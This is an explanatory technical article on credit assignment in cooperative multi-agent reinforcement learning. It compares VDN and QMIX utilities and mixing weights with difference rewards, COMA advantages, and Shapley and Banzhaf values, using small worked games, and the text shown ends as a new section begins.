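# Whether learned per-agent utilities measure individual contributions to a team outcome

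## How agents learn from one shared team reward

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several AI agents learn a joint task by trial and error. Often the team gets a single score, and the agents get no individual scores. Value decomposition methods train a function for each agent, called its utility, that scores the agent's possible actions. They then combine the utilities into one prediction of how well the team will do. Researchers often interpret an agent's utility scores as a measure of its contribution to the team, but others hold that the scores only rank that agent's own options.

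Suppose two agents finish a task together, and at the deciding step the first agent's utility for its action is 7 and the second's is 1. Whether these numbers show that the first agent contributed more depends on what training pushed them towards.

### One reward, many partial views

The team reward is a single reward signal that all agents share. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017), which began the current line of methods, studied it in small two-player grid games. In one of them, Fetch, the players cross a map to collect objects and bring them back to a drop point. The team gets 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. Both players receive the full amount, so the reward doesn't show which of them did the work.

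Each player also sees only a window that reaches two squares to either side and four squares ahead, so a reward often arrives for something that happened out of view. This is partial observation, and its standard formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Amato (2024) describes the model in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*. The world has a true state $s$, which the agents do not see. At each step, every agent $i$ picks an action $a_i$ at the same time. The team receives one reward $r$, which depends on the state and on all the actions together, and each agent receives its own observation.

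An agent usually does better if it remembers past steps, because one observation gives little information about the state. Its history $h_i$ is the sequence of its observations and actions so far. In practice, a recurrent neural network replaces the full sequence with a running summary that it updates at each step. Bold letters refer to the whole team, so $\mathbf{h}$ is all the agents' histories and $\mathbf{a}$ is their joint action.

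### Predicting the team's future

Most of these methods build on Q-learning, which was designed for a single agent. The action value $Q(h,a)$ is the expected total future reward if an agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ and acts well from then on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. An agent with the exact $Q$ would only need to take the action with the highest value.

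The true $Q$ is unknown, so Q-learning corrects each prediction using a slightly later one, without waiting for all future rewards. Suppose the network predicts 8 for an action. The agent takes it, receives a reward of 3, and reaches a situation where the best next action has a predicted value of 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the better-informed estimate, called the target, is $3 + 0.9 \times 10 = 12$. The difference between the target and the prediction, here 4, is the temporal-difference error, and training adjusts the network to reduce its square.

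For a team, the same recipe applies to the joint value $Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})$, the learned prediction of the team's total future reward given what all agents have seen and what they all do. The temporal-difference loss for one recorded step is

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(y - Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\big)^2, \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q^{-}_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h}',\mathbf{a}')$$

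where $\mathbf{h}'$ is the next set of histories and $Q^{-}_{\text{tot}}$ is an older copy of the network. Training holds that copy fixed for a while so that the target does not move with every adjustment. The recorded steps come from a store of past play, the replay buffer, out of which the algorithm draws batches.

### Why the simple approaches fall short

In independent Q-learning, each agent runs its own Q-learning on the shared reward, with its own target, $y_i = r + \gamma \max_{a_i'} Q^{-}_i(h_i',a_i')$. Each agent's surroundings include teammates who are also learning, so the situation it tries to predict keeps changing. It also has to account for rewards that a teammate earned out of its sight. Sunehag and colleagues point to a 1998 result in which independent learners fail on a game with two agents, three actions each and no state. Even so, *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation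 for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) calls independent learning a surprisingly strong baseline in practice. Designers can also write a separate reward for each agent by hand (difference rewards are the best-known kind), but that tends to require knowledge of the whole system.

At the other extreme, Sunehag and colleagues treated the team as a single agent whose action is the joint action. This often left one agent active and the other idle, which they call the lazy agent problem. They give the example of a two-player football team trained on the number of goals it scores. If one player is already the better shot, the team does worse on average when the weaker player shoots, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting.

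The centralised approach can also involve more joint actions than any computer can search. The 2020 paper by Rashid and colleagues introduced a benchmark of battles from the video game StarCraft II, with a separate agent for each unit. In one scenario, 27 marines face 30 enemies. A marine can move in four directions, stop, do nothing (if it is dead), or attack any one of the 30 enemies, which makes 36 actions, although not all of them are legal at every moment. The number of joint actions is $36^{27}$, or about $10^{42}$. The team would have to search these during training as well as when it acts, because computing the target involves a $\max$ over joint actions at every recorded step.

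### Train together, act apart

The usual compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm may use any information, including the true state and every agent's observations and actions. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato notes that no one has formally defined the idea, and takes it to cover any information or coordination that is available during learning but not afterwards.

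For this to work, the agents' separate choices have to add up to the choice a central controller would have made. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, gave this requirement its name, individual-global-max or IGM. Utilities $Q_1,\dots,Q_n$ satisfy IGM for a joint value $Q_{\text{tot}}$ when

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1,a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n,a_n)\Big)$$

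Here $\arg\max$ means "the action that gives the highest value". In words: if each agent picks the best action by its own utility, the result is the best joint action. (Where several actions tie for best, the two sides are sets, and the sets have to match.)

IGM has two benefits. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes it as the condition under which decentralised execution requires no messages or tie-breaking convention at run time. It also makes the best joint action easy to find. If each of the 27 marines picks the highest of its 36 utilities, they check only 972 numbers in all, and their combined choice is guaranteed to have the highest joint value of all $10^{42}$ combinations. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) regards this easier search as the main benefit, and points out that it would help a single agent whose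 actions have many parts just as much.

### VDN adds the utilities up

The simplest way to guarantee IGM is to make the joint value a sum. This is the value-decomposition network, or VDN, of Sunehag and colleagues:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

Each agent has a small recurrent network that takes in its own observations and outputs one utility per available action. The algorithm sums the utilities of the actions the agents took and uses the total as the joint value in the loss. Each term of the sum depends on only one agent's action, so the sum is largest when each agent takes its highest-utility action, as IGM requires. For the same reason, the maximum in the target splits into one maximum per agent, which makes the target $r + \gamma \sum_i \max_{a_i'} Q^{-}_i(h_i',a_i')$.

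In the opening case, VDN's joint value is $7 + 1 = 8$.

Sunehag and colleagues compared this design with independent and centralised learners on seven tasks, with ten training runs each, and the architectures with value decomposition did much better. A sum cannot express an interaction, where the value of one agent's action depends on what another does. A toy game in the 2020 paper by Rashid and colleagues illustrates the problem. The first agent chooses between two rooms. In the safe room, the team always gets 7. In the other room, each agent chooses A or B, and the team gets 0 if both choose A, 1 if they differ, and 8 if both choose B.

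The best strategy is to choose the second room and then have both agents play B. But no sum of two utilities reproduces that room's payoffs of 0, 1, 1 and 8. If all four outcomes count equally, the closest additive fit is −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5, and the trained VDN ended up near it, at −1.87, 2.31, 2.33 and 6.51. VDN ranked the outcomes in the room correctly but undervalued the best one. Since 6.51 is less than the 7 available in the safe room, the first agent chose the safe room, and the team received 7 instead of 8.

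### QMIX puts a network in place of the sum

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, noticed that IGM does not need a sum. It is enough that the joint value never falls when one agent's utility rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

To see why, suppose that, starting from any joint action, one agent switches to the action that maximizes its own utility. That agent's utility rises or stays the same, so $Q_{\text{tot}}$ cannot fall. Repeating this for every other agent gives the joint action in which each agent maximizes its own utility. No switch lowers $Q_{\text{tot}}$, so no joint action has a higher value than this one.

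The derivative in this condition is the gradient credit, the rate at which the joint value changes with one agent's utility. It is always 1 in VDN, but it varies in QMIX because a small neural network, called the mixing network, combines the agents' utilities into $Q_{\text{tot}}$. *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2021) reports a configuration in which the mixing network's first layer of weights has one row per agent and 32 columns, and its second layer turns the 32 intermediate values into one number.

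QMIX generates these weights with separate networks, called hypernetworks, which take the true state $s$ as input. A final absolute-value function keeps the weights from going negative. Because the weights depend on the state, the same two utilities can combine differently early and late in a battle. Rashid and colleagues route the state through the hypernetworks because feeding it into the mixer alongside the utilities would force the joint value to change in only one direction as the state inputs increase, and there is no reason to require that. The mixer's biases (constant terms) also come from the state and can be negative, so they can raise or lower the joint value without belonging to any agent.

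*ReMIX* (2023) derives the gradient credit for a mixer of this shape. Agent $i$'s utility reaches the output along 32 paths, one through each intermediate value. Each path's term is the product of its weights and the slope of the activation function, and the gradient credit is the sum of these terms. None of the factors is negative, so the gradient credit is not negative either, and IGM holds by construction.

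On the two-room game, QMIX learned the values 0, 1, 1 and 8 to two decimal places and chose the right room. Across the 14 StarCraft scenarios of the 2020 paper, it had the highest average win rate of the methods tested. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) applies the same mixer, with the same absolute-value trick and loss, to teams of language-model agents.

QMIX also cannot represent some team values, because its mixer never lowers the team value when an agent's utility rises. Each agent's actions must therefore keep the same ranking whatever the other agents do. In a minimal example from Garrido-Merchán, two agents each have two actions. The team's value is 8 if both choose the first action, 0 if both choose the second, and −12 if they differ. When the first agent plays its first action, the second agent's first action is better than its second by 20. When the first agent plays its second action, the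 second agent's first action is worse by 12. No single ranking fits both situations, so QMIX cannot represent these values, even though they can satisfy IGM. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Baisero, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that later methods, including QPLEX and QFIX, can represent every joint value compatible with IGM.

### One update, from the reward back to one agent

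The two agents in the earlier example have utilities 7 and 1. If the recorded step is a pick-up in Fetch, worth 3 points to the team, a VDN update runs as follows.

1. The algorithm draws the step from the replay buffer. Each agent's network computes the utility of the action that agent took, 7 and 1, and the sum gives a joint value of 8.
2. The older copies of the networks score the next situation. Say the best next actions have utilities of 6 and 4, which makes 10 together.
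3. The target is $y = 3 + 0.9 \times 10 = 12$, so the error is $12 - 8 = 4$ and the loss is 16.
4. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for tracing an error back through a network, finds how the loss changes with each utility. The answer is $-2 \times 4 \times 1 = -8$ for both, since the gradient credit in a sum is 1.
5. Training moves each utility against its gradient. If one could adjust the utilities directly, with a step size of 0.1, each would rise by 0.8, to 7.8 and 1.8.

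Both utilities rise by the same amount whichever agent picked up the object, because the reward enters the update only as a 3 for the team. The utilities can still diverge over thousands of updates, since each network takes only its own agent's history and action as input, and some histories predict the team's rewards better than others.

With QMIX, only the fourth step changes in kind. Suppose that in this state the mixer acts like $Q_{\text{tot}} = 0.5\,Q_1 + 2\,Q_2 + 2.5$. The joint value is again 8, and if the target is again 12, so is the error again 4. But the gradient credits are now 0.5 and 2. The first agent's utility rises by 0.4 and the second's by 1.6, to 7.4 and 2.6. (The same error also adjusts the hypernetworks, which the arithmetic leaves out.)

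In a real network, training cannot set a utility by hand. It changes the parameters $\theta_i$ of agent $i$'s network, and the chain rule gives the full path from the team's error to those parameters:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i} = -2\,\big(y - Q_{\text{tot}}\big)\cdot \frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i}\cdot \frac{\partial Q_i}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The error $y - Q_{\text{tot}}$ is the same for every agent, and the gradient credit scales it up or down. The last factor describes how the output of agent $i$'s network changes with its parameters. When several agents share one network, as they often do to speed up learning, their gradient terms are added together.

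VDN trains each utility $Q_i$ only through the team's total and gives it no target of its own. The loss compares the sum of the agents' utilities with a target that combines the undivided team reward with the sum of their next-step utilities. Training therefore changes a utility only to bring the team's total closer to the team's target. Sunehag and colleagues write that each utility is "learned implicitly rather than from any reward specific to agent" $i$. In independent Q-learning, each agent does have its own target, the $y_i$ given earlier, and one can check the agent's predictions against it.

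## What an agent's contribution could mean

VDN and QMIX give no agent its own training target, so anyone who reads their utilities as contributions needs an outside standard to check them against. Several standards exist, some from research on rewarding large groups of learning agents and others from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve together and how they might divide the proceeds. These standards often disagree, and very small games are enough to show where.

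### Three games with the same outcome

In each game, two agents simultaneously choose whether to work or idle. The game then ends, so the team reward is also the team's total future reward.

| Game | Both idle | Only agent 1 works | Only agent 2 works | Both work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Joint | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Substitute | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In the separate game, the agents do unrelated jobs worth 6 and 2. In the joint game, both agents are needed, as when two people carry a table that neither can lift alone. In the substitute game, either agent can produce the whole outcome, and the other's action then adds nothing.

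When both agents work, the team earns 8 in all three games. The games differ only in what the team would have earned if an agent had idled. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove more generally that two systems can have identical agents and the same distribution of rewards even though the first agent's action affects the expected reward in only one of them. The two systems can be told apart using records that pair each reward with the actions behind it, but not using the rewards alone.

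### The difference reward

The difference reward is the team reward minus what it would have been if agent $i$ had taken some default action $c_i$ and everyone else had acted as they did:

$$D_i = r(s,\mathbf{a}) - r\big(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},c_i)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all agents except $i$. If idling is the default and both agents work, the difference rewards in the separate game are $8-2=6$ for agent 1 and $8-6=2$ for agent 2. In the joint game they are both 8, because the team gets nothing if either agent idles. In the substitute game they are both 0, because one agent's work is enough to earn the full team reward.

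Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, call this quantity the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would be like without him. They wanted a training signal for large groups that share one reward, where an agent can hardly distinguish the effect of its own behaviour from everyone else's. Subtracting the second term removes much of that noise. Because the second term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ did, any change in its action that raises $D_i$ raises the team reward by the same amount.

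That guarantee holds for every choice of default. Suppose the default in the separate game is to work. Agent 1 now scores 0 for working and −6 for idling, where before it scored 6 and 0. Working still scores 6 more than idling, so an agent that learns from these scores would learn the same thing. But agent 1's measured contribution from working is 6 if the default is to idle and 0 if the default is to work.

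One natural default is a null move, which in effect removes the agent from the system. Wolpert and Tumer found that agents almost always learned better with a default close to their average move, even when that average was not a legal move (a third of each of three possible actions, for example). So the default that trains agents well need not be the one that best matches the everyday idea of a contribution.

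The formula can also be applied to a single step. In Fetch, a grid game used by Sunehag and colleagues, a step towards a distant object earns no immediate reward. The step's difference reward, compared with standing still, is therefore 0, even if the team could not have collected the object without that step.

### COMA's advantage

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that a good default is hard to choose in many applications, and that difference rewards usually need extra runs of a simulator. Their method, COMA, avoids both problems. It trains a central network, the critic, to predict the team's future return for any joint action, and it compares the agent's action with the average over everything that agent might have done:

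$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},a_i')\big)$$

The policy $\pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)$ is the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a_i'$ after its history $h_i$. The other agents' actions stay fixed, as in the difference reward. Because $Q$ predicts the whole future return, a useful step towards a distant object can get credit here.

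If each agent works half the time, then when agent 2 works, agent 1's baseline in the separate game is $0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5$, so its advantage for working is 3. Agent 2's advantage is 1. Both agents' advantages are 4 in the joint game and 0 in the substitute game. In each game, an agent's advantage for working equals its difference reward against idling, multiplied by the probability that it would have idled.

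The advantage compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour. This is useful for improving that behaviour, but it gives a dependable agent almost no credit for its contribution. Suppose training succeeds and agent 1 now works 99% of the time. Its advantage for working in the separate game drops from 3 to 0.06, though its work still adds 6 to the team reward. Averaged over the agent's own choices, the advantage is always zero.

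The same comparison appears in earlier work under the name aristocrat utility. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, tested it on up to 1,000 agents, each of which decided whether to include one faulty device in a combined instrument. Agents trained on the aristocrat utility did best, and agents trained on the shared reward had trouble learning at all. But the aristocrat utility's baseline depends on the agent's policy, so an agent changes the utility as it learns from it. Foerster and colleagues avoid this problem by using the advantage only to adjust policies, where the baseline's expected effect on the update is zero. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), COMA has been very influential but is not widely used, since newer methods tend to outperform it.

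### The Shapley value

Difference rewards can add up to more than the total to be shared. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses a game worth 1 if everybody takes part and 0 otherwise. Any player's departure would reduce the total from 1 to 0, so each player's marginal contribution is 1. The group can't give every player 1 out of a total of 1, so it needs some system of weights.

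Lloyd Shapley's solution starts from a function $v(S)$ that gives the value of every coalition $S$, including the empty one, which is worth 0. The agents then enter an empty room one at a time, in random order, and each receives the amount by which its arrival raises the value of the group inside. An agent's Shapley value is its average over all the orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} p_S\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big], \qquad p_S = \frac{|S|!\,(n-1-|S|)!}{n!}$$

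The full team $N$ has $n$ agents, and the sum covers every coalition $S$ that leaves out agent $i$. The weight $p_S$ is the probability that exactly the agents in $S$ are inside when agent $i$ arrives. With two agents there are only two orders, so agent 1's value is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(\{1\}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

For the three games, let a coalition's value be what the team earns when the coalition's members work and everyone else idles. In the separate game, agent 1 adds 6 and agent 2 adds 2 whichever arrives first, so their Shapley values are 6 and 2. In the joint game, the first arrival adds 0 and the second adds 8, so each agent's Shapley value is the average, 4. In the substitute game, the first adds 8 and the second adds 0, so each agent's value is again 4.

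The main argument for this particular average is that no other rule satisfies all of these axioms:

- Efficiency: the agents' values add up to the value of the full team.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every coalition of the others get the same value.
- Dummy player: an agent that adds nothing to any coalition gets 0.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each agent's value is the sum of its values in the two.

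(Some lists have three axioms. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry gives Shapley's original version, where the efficiency axiom already implies that agents who add nothing get nothing.)

Efficiency and symmetry alone determine the Shapley values in the joint and substitute games. In both, the agents are interchangeable and the total is 8, so each must get 4. The difference reward distinguishes the joint game, where the team needs both agents, from the substitute game, where it can spare either one, but the Shapley value does not.

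The Shapley value can give credit to an agent the team could do without, and whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, applies the value to markets, where the aim is to divide money. In one example, traders own single gloves and a matched pair sells for $1. With two right gloves and one left, the owner of the left glove gets about 67 cents and the other two get about 17 cents each. Either right-glove owner could leave without reducing the group's total, so each one's difference reward would be 0. The competitive market price of a right glove would also be 0. The Shapley value still gives both owners some credit for their bargaining power, since the left glove is worthless without one of them.

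A similar choice comes up in training language models. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) aims to encourage varied reasoning by valuing a group of sampled answers according to how many distinct lines of reasoning it covers.

If two answers follow the same line, removing either one leaves the coverage unchanged, so each gets a difference-style credit of 0, as in the substitute game. The Shapley value instead splits the credit for that line equally between them.

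*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) applies the two-agent formula to pairs of language models. GPT-5 scored 0.932 alone, averaged over 32 tasks, but its Shapley value in a pair with a weaker partner was 0.668. The formula implies that adding GPT-5 to that partner raised the score by 0.404, since the average of 0.932 and 0.404 is 0.668. An agent that is strong alone can therefore have a low Shapley value because the pair works badly together.

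### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value uses the same marginal contributions but gives every coalition of the other agents equal weight, as the lecture slides *Applied Cooperative Game Theory* set out:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

With two agents, the only coalitions of the other agents are the empty one and the single teammate. Each gets a weight of one half, as in the Shapley formula, so the two values always agree in this case and can differ only when there are three or more agents.

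Suppose three agents earn 12 if all of them work and nothing otherwise. Each agent's difference reward against idling is 12. If the agents join one at a time, an agent adds 12 only when it joins last, which happens in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 4. The other two agents can form four coalitions (nobody, either one alone, or both), and the agent adds 12 only when it joins both, so its Banzhaf value is $12/4 = 3$.

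The Banzhaf values here sum to 9, which leaves 3 of the 12 unassigned. Nowak, in *On an Axiomatization of the Banzhaf Value without the Additivity Axiom*, notes that the value is well known not to be efficient. It does satisfy 2-efficiency, which means that if two agents merge into one, the merged agent's value equals the sum of their separate values. Merging two of the three agents here leaves a two-agent game in which each agent has a Banzhaf value of 6, and $3+3=6$. The Shapley value lacks this property, because the merged agent gets 6 while the two separate agents got 8 in total. This matters when it is unclear what counts as one agent, for instance when a designer could build the same system as one program or two.

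### Agreement without interaction

The table gives the results when every agent works. The COMA values are calculated as if each agent works half the time, and they happen to match the Shapley values in the joint game only because of that assumption.

| Game | Difference reward against idling | COMA's advantage | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 6 and 2 | 3 and 1 | 6 and 2 | 6 and 2 |
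| Joint | 8 and 8 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| Substitute | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| Three agents, all needed | 12 each | 6 each | 4 each | 3 each |

In the separate game, the difference reward, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value are equal because agent 1 adds 6 whatever agent 2 does, so any average of its additions is also 6. COMA's advantage is smaller because its baseline already includes some work. When the agents' efforts interact, the amount agent 1 adds depends on agent 2, and each formula accounts for that dependence differently.

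Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this is unavoidable. Giving each agent one fixed number, so that the numbers in any group add up to the group's value, is possible only if the agents never interact. In the joint game, each agent alone is worth 0, so each would need the number 0, but the pair is worth 8. Agent $i$ always has a separate contribution for each set $S$ of teammates already present, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. In the joint game, agent 1's contribution is 0 without agent 2 and 8 with it. Any single score for agent 1 has to omit one of these values or blend them.

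The two agents' difference rewards sum to 8 in the separate game, 16 in the joint game and 0 in the substitute game, while the team reward is 8 in each. They are therefore shares of the team reward only where efforts simply add up. Even when individual scores do sum to the team total, agents that follow them can make the team worse off. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) gives an example with six drivers whose travel costs sum to the group's total cost. When a new short-cut opens and each driver keeps choosing their own lowest-cost route, every driver's cost rises from 83 to 92.

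### What would have happened instead

Each of these formulas requires the value of something that did not happen. The difference reward requires the outcome under a default action, and COMA requires predictions for actions the agent didn't take. The Shapley and Banzhaf values require a value for every coalition. The 27 marines in the StarCraft scenario described earlier can form $2^{27}$, or about 134 million, coalitions, and almost none of these ever fought a battle.

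Shapley values also depend on what a missing agent is assumed to do. Shapley takes $v(S)$ to be the amount a coalition can be sure of winning whatever the outsiders do. That suits a market with rivals, but teammates who share a reward have no reason to obstruct each other. *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021) compares three substitutes for an absent agent in trained teams: it does nothing, acts at random, or copies the action of a randomly chosen teammate. In one experiment, the Shapley values under "do nothing" and "copy a teammate" differed by 73.1 reward units on average, while those under the two random substitutes differed by 20.5. The paper argues for "do nothing" because randomly acting agents incur penalties that lower the value of most coalitions. That reason is sensible, but it is a judgement about the task and does not follow from Shapley's axioms.

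The alternative outcome may not be possible. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* describes replacing an agent's states over time with a fixed value and leaving the rest of the record alone, even though the result may break the system's own dynamics. If one robot swerved to avoid another and the second robot's states were replaced, the edited record would still show the first robot swerving, but with nothing to avoid. This is an advantage for training, because nobody has to work out how events would otherwise have unfolded. It is harder to defend as an account of what the second robot contributed.

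### An action and an agent's presence

An agent's contribution can mean what its action added, given that it was on the team, or what the team gained from having it at all. Suppose that in the substitute game agent 1 works, agent 2 idles because it can see that agent 1 is doing the job, and the team earns 8. If agent 1 had idled too at that moment, the team would have earned nothing, so agent 1's action contributed 8, which is its difference reward. But if agent 1 had never been on the team, agent 2 would have done the job and the team would still have earned 8, so agent 1's presence contributed 0.

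The Shapley values here depend on how one values the coalitions. If we assume that agent 2 would still idle if it were alone, as it did in the actual event, the values are 8 for agent 1 and 0 for agent 2. If we assume that each coalition does the best it can, both values are 4. *Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that trains agents on Shapley values. Its theory takes the second approach, valuing a coalition by the best return its members can reach.

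Ben-Gal and Tong make a related distinction between removal, which runs the system without an agent, and retention, which keeps the agent and averages over the answers it might have produced. In their example, two language-model agents answer a question, and a router delivers agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. A correct answer earns 1. Suppose agent 1 is right and agent 2 is wrong, so the expected reward is 0.8. Without agent 1, the router would have to deliver the wrong answer, so agent 1's removal contribution, the benefit of having it on the team, is the full 0.8. If agent 1 gets this question right nine times in ten, redrawing its answer gives an expected reward of $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. Its retention contribution, the benefit of this answer over its average one, is therefore only $0.8 - 0.72 = 0.08$.

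Removing an agent is also not always possible. A router can choose among the remaining agents, but a chain in which one agent plans, another solves and a third checks may stop working without the solver. When removal is possible, it can reveal effects that no single action shows. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) studies a system in which language models of different sizes propose strategies, vote on one another's proposals and share a memory. It computes an agent's Shapley value by removing the agent from all three roles. The largest model was valuable as a judge even on tasks assigned to smaller models, a contribution that would be missed by looking only at which model solved each task.

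In simulated teams, researchers often use a "do nothing" action as a stand-in for absence. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, copy the simulator at every step, replace one agent's action with "do nothing" in each copy, and average the resulting difference rewards over an evaluation period. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents, which makes the measure practical where Shapley values are not. But it averages the effects of individual actions, which can differ from the effect of removing the agent from the team. A warehouse robot that stands still for one step may still be blocking an aisle, and its teammates are where they are partly because of what it did before.

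## The case that utilities and mixing weights show each agent's share

Many researchers who build value decomposition methods describe them as a way to learn how much each agent contributes. The idea already appears in the 2018 QMIX paper. Rashid and colleagues explain that earlier methods for coordinating a team needed a designer to specify in advance which agents depend on each other. QMIX does not need this information. They instead assume that each agent always contributes to the team reward and "learns the magnitude of its contribution in each state".

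Later papers make this claim about particular numbers. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *MIXRTs*, write that an agent with a larger mixing weight generally "makes a greater contribution to the team". Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Identity-Aware Learning for Multi-Agent Value Decomposition*, write that "credits can be considered as the agent contributions". Zhou, Zhang and Fan (2024), in *AIR*, still introduce credit assignment as the problem of helping each agent "discern its contribution to the collective performance", and present value decomposition as the solution. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes a credit for each agent and presents it as an easily understood explanation of the team's behaviour. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) describes several works in this line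 as attempts to understand cooperation through agent-level contributions.

Utilities and mixing weights are appealing partly because training already produces them, while Shapley values and difference rewards require extra computation. Liu, Zhu and Chen (2023), in *NA²Q*, also object that explanations computed after training, including Shapley values, take a lot of computation and often misrepresent the model. A score that the model uses to make its prediction can't misrepresent the prediction in that way.

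### Several candidates for the share

These papers use different numbers to measure an agent's share. Take the earlier QMIX example, where the two agents' utilities are 7 and 1 and the mixer acts like $Q_{\text{tot}} = 0.5\,Q_1 + 2\,Q_2 + 2.5$. The first agent matters seven times as much as the second if we compare utility levels, but only a quarter as much if we compare gradient credit. If we multiply each utility by its weight, the agents account for 3.5 and 2 of the joint value of 8, and the remaining 2.5 belongs to neither.

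The evidence for VDN concerns utility levels, and the claim about MIXRTs concerns weights. NA²Q uses something like the product of the two. Contrastive identity-aware learning uses the gradient credit, which Liu and colleagues justify by analogy with tools for explaining neural networks. Those tools differentiate a network's output with respect to each input, and a large derivative means the output is sensitive to that input. Liu and colleagues collect the gradient credits over a whole episode because they think one step gives too little information about an agent's contribution.

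### Two players in Fetch

The best early evidence comes from Fetch, a grid game in which a pick-up earns the team 3 points and a delivery earns it 5. After training VDN, Sunehag and colleagues plotted the joint value, both players' utilities and the scoring events over one episode. They coloured each event by the player responsible, information that training had not used. The joint value rises before each reward and drops shortly afterwards, as a good prediction should. Each player's utility generally rises before that player's own events. For example, the second player's utility spikes just before it makes a delivery. They conclude that VDN had learned to split the joint value into "sensible components".

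This result is striking because a single VDN update doesn't distinguish the player that scored from its partner, so the separation has to come from the players' different histories. A player carrying an object towards the drop point has good reason to expect 5 points, while its partner on the far side of the map may have no sign that a reward is coming. The players also shared one set of network weights in this experiment, which makes their curves easier to compare.

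Sunehag and colleagues give a more general reason to expect this. Suppose the team reward is the sum of two parts, each of which depends on only one agent's observation and action. The expected future reward then splits as well:

$$Q(s,\mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t-1} r_1(o_{1,t},a_{1,t})\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t-1} r_2(o_{2,t},a_{2,t})\Big]$$

The first term is the future reward from agent 1's events, and it presumably depends mostly on what agent 1 sees and does. If so, a utility that takes only agent 1's history as input can approximate this term, and a sum of utilities has the right form for the joint value.

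Fetch suits this argument well because every reward event belongs to one player, who can usually anticipate it. The evidence is also limited to a single plotted episode, with no measure of how closely the curves match the events and no count of how often they match in other episodes or training runs.

Even a perfect split by events can miss a contribution. In Checkers, another game in the same paper, the team gains 10 points when the first player eats an apple and loses 10 when that player eats a lemon. For the second player, the gain and loss are 1 point each. A wall of lemons separates both players from the apples, so the second player should clear a path for the first. Suppose one lemon blocks the way to one apple. If the second player eats the lemon and the first eats the apple, counting by events gives the second player −1 and the first 10.

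But if the second player had left the lemon alone, the team would have earned nothing, because the first player would have had to lose 10 points on the lemon to win 10 on the apple. Eating the lemon therefore added 9 points. The reward in Checkers still divides neatly between the players, but the argument fails at its next step because the first player's future rewards depend heavily on what its partner does. Sunehag and colleagues plotted the learned utilities only for Fetch, so their paper doesn't show what VDN's utilities look like in a game like this.

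### Three ways to extract a share

VDN's utilities were a by-product of training. Later researchers designed methods partly so that a person could read off the shares.

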